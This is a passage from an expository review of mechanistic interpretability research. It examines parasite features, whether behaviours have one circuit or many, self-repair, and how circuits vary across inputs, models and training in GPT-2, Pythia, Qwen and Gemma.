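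### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. One good reason to do so is that neurons can read linear features in one step. The restriction also didn't seem to exclude much in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. However, a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences of symbols did store them nonlinearly, in "onion" representations.

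Still, a rule that allows only linear features would be too strict for physics. It would exclude the temperature of a gas, which isn't a linear function of its molecules' velocities.

The rule is also too lenient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses singular and plural verbs correctly and has an added neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Its activation, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The activation along a direction that controls the verb, n, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and n = −1, and a sentence about one woman has g = 1 and n = −1.

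Suppose a researcher describes these activations with the coordinates

u = g + n

w = g

The man's sentence has u = −2 and w = −1, and the woman's has u = 0 and w = 1. If the researcher copies u from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's sentence has u = 0 and w = −1. Converting back gives n = u − w = 1, so the model chooses a plural verb, as in "the man are". The choice of coordinates has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, which never happens when the model runs normally. The experiment can therefore wrongly appear to have found a gender feature that controls the number of the verb.

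Sutter and Yao's team call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one.

They also found parasite features in real models without adding any neurons. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding a linear step on two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama-3.1 8B, another map found an apparent variable for the carried 1 in addition, which searches with rotations had failed to locate reliably. Copying this variable changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm.

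But the model could add almost as well without the two dimensions that the map used. Removing them reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions made essentially no difference. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, so this isn't conclusive. However, the information that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one could also be used to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if it was a genuine carried 1.

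Researchers disagree about whether an intervention like this is always misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which an intervention uses a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a problem. The gender example suggests a more specific test, which is whether the supposed feature varies in normal sentences along the direction that controls the verb. Gender doesn't, because n is −1 whether the sentence is about one man or one woman. When Sutter and colleagues looked at genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the one that changed the output.

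Linear maps could also be restricted further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't make a vector longer. Applying this limit to DAS would prevent a map from magnifying a small difference between inputs until it changed the output. It wouldn't exclude every parasite feature, though, because it still allows rotations.

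### Complexity, new inputs and random baselines

Researchers could instead allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. A lookup table for a million objects would then need much stronger evidence than a single direction would. Researchers who worked with probes debated the same trade-off for years without agreeing on how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity. The penalty would also do little to rule out parasite features, which need only simple maps. It could also exclude a variable that a network uses but stores in a complicated form.

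One natural limit is to count only functions that the next layer can compute, since the network can't immediately use information that the next layer can't extract. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder for a similar reason. But a network might take three layers to decode a variable before using it, and a one-layer limit would miss it.

Testing maps on new inputs is a good way to catch memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. However, their flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The parasite feature in Pythia also worked on sentences kept out of training.

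Requiring generalisation can also exclude real features. Suppose a model stores one fact about each of fifty people and looks up each fact separately. A map trained on forty of these facts may be unable to predict the other ten, even though the model uses all fifty.

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows how much of a score comes from the search itself. Geiger and colleagues made this comparison for hierarchical equality, a task with a 16-dimensional input. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there were many more random directions to choose from. Large language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so a random baseline is useful even for rotations. Heap and colleagues recommend such baselines for SAEs too.

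A trained network can use a feature that is just as easy to find in a random network. For example, the identity of the current token can be read from both, and the trained network certainly needs it. A score that only matches the random baseline is therefore poor evidence for the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is absent. Beating the baseline isn't enough either, because a parasite feature requires a direction that systematically controls the output, and a trained network is more likely than a random one to have such a direction.

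### What would settle the point

The best test would use pairs of networks that solve the same task with different algorithms. Researchers would write the weights by hand so that they knew which algorithm each network used. In the colour task, one network could pass the colour along and another could first compute whether the object is matched. Researchers would decide in advance which maps to allow and which other checks a feature must pass. A satisfactory rule would find the "matched" variable in the network that computes it but not in the other. Unrestricted maps would fail because they would find the variable in both.

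A rule that passed this test on many such pairs would still have to work on trained networks, where the algorithm is unknown. The most informative result there would be a feature in a pretrained language model that a nonlinear map could capture and no linear map could. The same kind of nonlinear map would have to fail on a copy of the model with random weights, and the original map would have to succeed on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Removing the feature would have to damage the behaviour it was supposed to explain, and its values in normal use would have to vary in the way that changes the output. One clear case would show that allowing only linear maps excludes real features. If careful searches across many models and tasks found none, the restriction would be much easier to defend for language models, even though it would be wrong for a gas.

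## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or several

Even if researchers agreed on which functions of the activations may count as features, two different sets of parts could explain the same behaviour on the same inputs. If both sets passed every test, it would be misleading to call either one "the" circuit. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given its assumptions, the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to ask whether the usual tests in interpretability determine a unique explanation.

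### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a", so an explanation has to identify which gates the network uses and where they are.

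They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the remaining neurons as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each one under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 different placements between them. The tests therefore failed to single out a circuit, an interpretation of a given circuit, an algorithm, or a location for a given algorithm.

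A made-up network with two neurons shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. The output is true if n₁ − n₂ is above 0.5.

| True inputs | n₁ = 2a + 2b | n₂ = ReLU(3a + 3b − 2) | n₁ − n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A researcher could say that n₁ computes "a or b", because it is above 0 whenever either input is true, and that n₂ computes "a and b", because it is above 1 only when both are. They could also say that n₁ computes "and", because it is above 2 only when both inputs are true, and that n₂ computes "or". Under both interpretations, the output is true when "or" holds and "and" doesn't.

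An intervention can distinguish between these readings. If we run the network with one true input and copy in n₁ = 4 from a run with two true inputs, n₁ − n₂ becomes 3 and the output stays true. The first reading predicts this because "or" was already true, whereas the second predicts that the output changes to false because "and" has just become true. Interventions might also resolve some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found when they began with circuits, because they checked those readings only on normal runs. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they had already passed the intervention tests.

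As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so if the whole network has any perfect circuits, it has at least that many.

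These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Any sub-network that gives the right answers counts as a circuit, so if ten connections make no difference to the output, each working circuit comes in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Keeping only the sparsest circuits would remove most of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues say sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one.

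A network that only has to compute XOR also has more capacity than it needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear trend beyond that. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer explanations for each one than a toy network of the same size. But it is also vastly larger, and nobody can enumerate its circuits to check.

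### When other parts take over

The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which are mostly inactive in normal use, were an early sign that some components of language models can take over for others. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensated after an experimenter removed an attention head or a whole layer. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

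Self-repair is another reason not to judge a component by ablating it alone. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 3 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Ablating only A lowers the score by 1, and ablating only B doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 4.

B is idle until somebody damages A, so the behaviour doesn't have two circuits in normal use. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that several circuits for the same task are present and active while a language model runs normally. To evaluate that claim, we need to distinguish parts that can change an answer from parts that can produce it.

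### The Lion King neurons

A recent example from Goodfire, about changing an answer, comes from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Like Arora and colleagues, Cammarata thinks single neurons are worth studying. The essay's working hypothesis, based on a preliminary estimate, is that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

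A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that only a small share of neurons matters much on any one run. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This leaves fewer candidates for a circuit, but the remaining neurons could still form many different circuits.

The essay's example is a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. Removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba", the hero, instead. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The 18 neurons clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show whether all of them are needed or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

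*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines both questions. It is a single-author preprint, and it uses small models (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) because the original model didn't fit in the available memory. Yavuz selected new groups of neurons and didn't test Goodfire's 18, so the results neither confirm nor refute the original example.

To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 neurons into a run on the full question, at the last token of the prompt only. The answer counted as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher score than "Scar". Arora and colleagues had changed answers in a similar way in their experiment on the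 capital of the state containing Dallas, but hadn't asked how many of the neurons were necessary.

Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested each of three models on the 10 or 11 it could answer, for 32 cases in total. Copying the 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Since a group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

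In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer. Yavuz identified these from the scores, without checking what text the model would write. For the *Lion King* question, the four-neuron subsets that Yavuz did check this way in Qwen3-1.7B all shared the same two neurons.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the alternative. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and because the confident cases also involved different questions.

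One would expect this pattern even if the mechanism were the same in every case. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping subsets that work. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight must share at least four. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, although subsets tended to have somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. The number of non-overlapping subsets may therefore be a better indication of how close the answer was to flipping than of how many circuits produced it.

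One would also expect a single chain to contain separate subsets that can each change an answer. If some of the 12 neurons feed the others, overwriting either group could flip the answer, just as opening either of two switches in series turns off a lamp even though there is only one electrical circuit.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that ablation can pick out neurons that have little to do with the content of the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference, a result that by the usual standard places the 12 in a circuit for capitals. However, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The answer depends on these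 neurons staying near their usual values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

The result was different for the *Lion King* type of question, where copying in values from an unrelated question lowered the margin by a median of 85 to 92%, depending on the model. These neurons do vary with the question, but part of their effect must come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba" in particular.

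### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues set a harder test using GPT-2 and the indirect object task: each circuit had to produce the right answer by itself. Their method learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. It favours small sets of connections that give the right name and whose removal ruins the model's performance. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

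Chen and colleagues obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Both predicted the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one of the circuits. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11% and were at least 91% accurate. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out the task.

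The paper's own removal test casts doubt on whether the two circuits are independent mechanisms. Deleting the first circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, but left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. If the second circuit could do the task independently within the full model, the model should still have succeeded. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off.

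There is evidence that different circuits for the same behaviour share a core. Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, which used 7,382 different connections between them. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, an overlap they describe as negligible. But those 11 were enough for the model to choose the right name over 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. Circuits that have few connections in common can therefore still share the ones that matter most to the behaviour.

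Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three connections, which were 86.7% accurate. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. When they excluded these three from the search, it found no circuit more than 80% accurate.

They still deny that the core is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left it at least 99.8% accurate, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. They also split the sentences by whether the right name comes first or second, and for each type they found sparse circuits that worked without the core. But this split changes the task, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name without detecting which name is repeated.

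The three-connection circuit may also do the task differently from the full model. Wang and colleagues classified its attention head as a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and pushes against that answer. In this circuit, the head receives no input that would direct its attention to a particular word, so it presumably attends to all of them about equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would push against "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit is sufficient to produce the correct answer, but it uses a method that the full model doesn't rely on and so doesn't explain the full model's behaviour.

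The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how strictly researchers define the behaviour. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to predict the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second.

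The way researchers disable the rest of the network also affects how much the circuits vary. A third method examines attention heads in an arbitrary order, and Chen and colleagues varied that order. The connections found in every run made up about half of an average circuit when they replaced unused connections with values from other inputs, but only about a seventh when they used zeros. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from using zeros, which put the model in states it would rarely reach.

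### Redundant parts and rival mechanisms

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Under mild assumptions, the score used to choose between two names is approximately a sum of contributions from many connections. There are so many possible sets of connections that many sets with little overlap must have nearly the same sum. Small differences between these sums don't change the answer as long as the right name is ahead by a clear margin.

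For example, suppose five components contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a total, and the model gives the right answer if the total is at least 6. The components that contribute 5 and 1 are sufficient, and so are the ones that contribute 4 and 2, although the two pairs share no components. All five components feed the same total on every run, and the later computation depends only on that total, so it would be odd to conclude that the model has no fixed circuit. Similarly, two samples of a gas can indicate its single temperature without sharing a molecule.

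A behaviour can have a fixed circuit even if several different sets of parts are each sufficient to produce it. The sets might redundantly carry the same quantity, in which case the circuit is all of them together with whatever reads their total. Finding several sufficient sets does count against the claim that one particular small set is the only one that could produce the behaviour.

But if the sets of heads computed different things along the way, they would be rival mechanisms, and a researcher who found only one could make wrong predictions about the model. For example, one set might locate the repeated name and direct attention away from it, while another compares how often each name occurs. If a prompt mentioned both names twice, the second mechanism could not distinguish them, but the first might still use their order.

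Defining *the* circuit as the smallest sufficient set of parts doesn't always give a unique answer. In the example with five components, six different pairs reach a total of 6. If a total of 5 were enough, the rule would give a unique answer, the largest component alone, but it would leave out four components that together contribute twice as much. A minimality rule can be a sensible convention for reporting results, but it can't show that the model doesn't use the parts left out.

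Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it excludes. For the five components, this would give the complete set. For a language model, the resulting explanation might be too large to be much help to a person trying to understand the model.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. An explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model could be good enough even if others exist. That seems right for many purposes, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about every mechanism that could restore it.

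### Telling one mechanism from two

Chen and colleagues' search could be tested on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Tracr can compile a simple program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers already use such networks to test circuit discovery. The search could be run on one network with a single mechanism for a task and on another with two independent mechanisms. If it found twenty circuits with little overlap in each network, finding twenty in GPT-2 would not be evidence for more than one mechanism.

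In a pretrained model, researchers could take two circuits with little overlap and give the first activations from a sentence where the answer is "Mary" and the second activations from one where it is "John". If both circuits contribute to one total, the model's preference should shift gradually as researchers switch more parts from one name's activations to the other's. If one circuit is only a backup, the model's answer should match the name given to the main circuit until researchers disable that circuit.

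To show that a behaviour has more than one circuit, researchers would need to find two that each reproduce the full model's probabilities, including its mistakes, and that each keep working in the full model when the other is removed. Both tests should replace the removed activations with activations from real inputs instead of zeros. The two circuits would also have to compute different intermediate variables, so that some intervention, such as changing the recorded position of the repeated name, affects one and not the other. If pairs of circuits kept failing these tests because they wrote the same quantity along the same direction, it would be better to say that the behaviour has one circuit with more parts than it needs.

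## Whether a circuit stays the same across inputs, models and levels of detail

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on one set of prompts may explain much less of it on another. In the 2023 study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, DeepMind researchers examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They found a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produced the letter of the right answer, and some of the heads seemed to work partly by tracking an option's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did. The model might have used other parts for the unfamiliar labels, or the same heads might have received different information. Later studies have tried to tell these possibilities apart by varying the inputs, the model and the size of the units that make up a circuit.

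### Pooling circuits from single examples

Researchers often build a circuit for a task by combining circuits from single examples. For each example, they score every unit of the network by its effect on the answer and keep the highest-scoring units. The task circuit consists of the units kept in at least a certain share of the examples.

For the French detector in the two-neuron layer, the task circuit can change a lot depending on the share of examples in which a component must appear. Component A responds to common French words, component B responds to accented letters, and we can add a component C that reads their total. Suppose half of the French sentences use A and C, and the other half use B and C. If a component must appear in at least 50% of the examples, the task circuit consists of A, B and C, which includes every component that any example uses. If the required share is 75%, the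 task circuit contains only C, one of the two components that each example uses.

A circuit is *consistent* if the same units recur across examples of a task, and *specific* if its units differ from those of other tasks. A circuit can have one property without the other. If the model also needed C for addition and for Spanish, C would be perfectly consistent but not specific, and a researcher would learn little from finding it about how the model detects French.

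Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the "Mary and John" task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples, kept the top 10% of units for each example, and pooled the units that were kept in at least half of the examples.

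They scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which Arora and colleagues had also used. EAP-IG estimates how much the answer would change if an experimenter replaced a unit's activation with its activation on a similar prompt that has a different answer. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with the activation, averaged over five steps between the prompts. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's units to zero and compared how much accuracy a task lost without its own circuit with how much it lost without another task's circuit.

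| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were therefore consistent but not very specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

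The consistency of the larger units can be less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components contains 24, and almost all of those EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. The resulting circuits for logical expressions and for the "Mary and John" task were identical, but this probably means little more than that Gemma depends on its MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

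This is a problem for studies that treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite research from 2024 in which the "Mary and John" task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. The model might use the same algorithm for both tasks, but some of those heads might be necessary for any task. Addition was the main exception to the lack of specificity. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

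The low consistency of the neuron circuits may be partly due to their size. A tenth of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of these probably have small effects that vary from one example to the next. Consistency was still low in smaller circuits, but the few neurons that recurred were important. On average, removing them lowered the models' accuracy by about half of its original value, beyond the drop caused by removing the same number of random neurons. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons could reproduce subject–verb agreement on new sentences.

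Circuits made of SAE features behaved much like neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, and they suggest why circuits vary between examples. In the "Mary and John" task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, but removing them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A sentence about Mary might use features for "Mary" and a sentence about Kelly might use features for "Kelly", so the model could follow the same procedure in both cases even though the circuits shared few features.

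These results make it hard to know what "the circuit for addition" refers to. If its units are heads and MLP blocks, much of it may be components that the model needs for every task. If its units are neurons, it leaves out most of what the model uses on any one example. The circuit also depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average (the share of components in either circuit that appear in both), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A description of a task's circuit should therefore specify the units, the scoring method, the inputs and how often a unit had to recur to be included.

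### Rare words and common words

Circuits with different parts may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the sixth word. Each of four conditions used words from a different frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands roughly as ordinary text does. To isolate the effect of frequency, the researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length.

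The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Their search removed a connection if the model's output hardly changed when the connection's contents were replaced with those from a prompt without the repetition.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Rare words also produced larger circuits in the four larger models. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones.

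Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by starting with the connections found in all five conditions. In the largest model, these alone achieved 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in just one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others, so these connections were almost as useful for words outside their own condition. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the connections common to all five.

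Repeating the search within a single band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others. Many sets of connections seem to do the same job, and each search seems to have found a different one, which can happen even when the inputs stay the same. The connections common to all five conditions also involved many previous-token heads and induction heads, which together can find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next.

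Makou and colleagues also tested this by copying the residual stream at the last word from a run with words in one frequency band into a run with words in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time at the best layer, and copying between bands worked about as well as copying within one. However, the best layer was always in the last quarter of the network, where the activations may already contain the word the model is about to output. The result is good evidence that the model stores the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds it in the same way.

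The researchers also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when they existed. They trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six networks, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing MLP blocks had the reverse effect. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore recognise two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, although two ways of copying might be harder to distinguish.

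Such a difference may go unnoticed with these prompts. The words before the repetition are all different, so a circuit would give the right answer whether it found the earlier occurrence of the last word alone or matched all five repeated words. The two procedures could give different answers if the last word also appeared among the ten unrelated words, followed by a different word. A circuit's accuracy on the original prompts can't show which procedure the model uses, or whether it uses the same one for rare and common words.

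A smaller experiment with subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Connections found in one frequency band transferred well to the others, although rare nouns didn't consistently produce larger circuits. In the copying task, the models' predictions settled on the right word in later layers for rare words than for common ones. Makou and colleagues don't know why, but this delay is compatible with a single mechanism.

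They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can make it look complete. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, not just those the search selected. In the largest model, doing so raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Such tests can therefore hide both missing connections and differences between circuits.

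### The same head with different inputs

Word frequency doesn't change how one would solve the copying task, but the order of the names can change how one would solve the "Mary and John" task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out why each attention head attends where it does. Let x be the vector of the token that the head attends from, and y the vector of the token it attends to. Before the head converts its scores into weights, the score for the pair is

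σ₁(x · u₁)(y · v₁) + σ₂(x · u₂)(y · v₂) + …

The directions u and v and the numbers σ come from the head's weights. The first term is large and positive if x points strongly along u₁ and y strongly along v₁. Each pair of directions is therefore a channel through which earlier components can steer the head's attention. Since x and y are sums of the outputs of earlier components, one can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. Franco and colleagues removed the most important contributions until the head no longer attended to the token. They called these contributions signals, and repeated the process for the attention heads that produced them.

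In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, and the 15 wordings made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to the wording. Small language models can therefore differ in which changes to a prompt alter their circuits.

One of GPT-2's name mover heads copied the answer in both groups of prompts, but the signals that guided it were very different. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attended to the marked name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, "Justin", so marking the second name would have led the name mover to the wrong answer. The signals in this prompt instead represented more general cues about parallel or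 repeated structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions based on other texts where each signal was strong. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fitted such texts reliably better than random ones, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The difference between the two groups was already visible in the directions of the signals, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

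Makou and colleagues compare this to their own result, since the head keeps its role while other details change. But the two cases may be quite different. In the copying task, connections found with one kind of prompt also worked for the others, but Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the signals for one name order would work for the other. If marking the second name works for finding Kelly but not Justin, GPT-2 has two ways of identifying the answer that share a last step. A single algorithm for the whole task, like the one Wang and colleagues proposed, would then combine two procedures.

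Translating the prompts had a similar effect in mGPT, a multilingual model, which used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but often with different signals. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so some signals must have been common to several languages. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although there were only six pairs of languages to compare.

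### Training, scale and random seeds

A circuit can also change as a model learns. Li and Subramani examined OLMo-2-1B at ten checkpoints during its training on about 4 trillion tokens. They built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, and counted a component as shared if it appeared in at least 95% of examples. In the first 32 billion tokens, shared components made up 44 to 67% of each example's circuit, depending on the task. The share then fell, staying between 19 and 26% on the "Mary and John" task for most of the remaining training. During a final phase on selected data, it fell to 7% on that task but rose to about 30% on the colour questions.

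The early consistency probably does not reflect well-organised skills, because the model's accuracy on most of the tasks was still close to chance. A model that has learned little may use much the same components whatever the prompt, so consistency is easier to interpret once the model can do the task.

Circuits varied more in larger models in the copying experiment. The share of a circuit's connections found in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest Pythia model to 27% in the largest. Yet the benefit of band-specific connections transferred better in the largest model (97%) than in the smallest (81%), so the larger models looked more specialised but were not. The number of connections may explain part of the trend, because a search has more equivalent routes to choose from in a network with more connections. Pythia-1B has only about 10,000 possible connections, compared with 81,000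 in the smaller Pythia-410M, and its circuits had slightly more in common (39% compared with 36%).

An earlier study by Curt Tigges and others (2024) followed the "Mary and John" circuit through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm seemed stable even though the heads that carried it out changed. Makou and colleagues note that Tigges and others compared circuits at the level of heads and didn't test whether the changes made any functional difference.

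Random seeds are harder to study because the same model must be trained several times, and most of the evidence comes from small networks. Makou and colleagues trained ten of their two-rule transformers from different seeds. Seven learned both rules, and six of those used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. The other learned the rules equally well but failed the test for this division, so networks with the same design and task don't always divide the computation in the same way. The modular addition networks of Yip and colleagues also differed from seed to seed.

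Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Mahaut and Franzon found that language models can repeat text in superficially similar ways using quite different computations. Similar outputs are therefore not enough to conclude that two models have the same circuit, or even the same algorithm.

### A stable role or the analyst's summary

These results could mean that a circuit's role is stable while its parts vary. The role would then be like a macroscopic variable, which has the same effect whichever detailed state produces it. The copying experiments best support this interpretation, because circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable. If this holds generally, it is more useful to ask what quantity the connections pass on than which connections make up the circuit.

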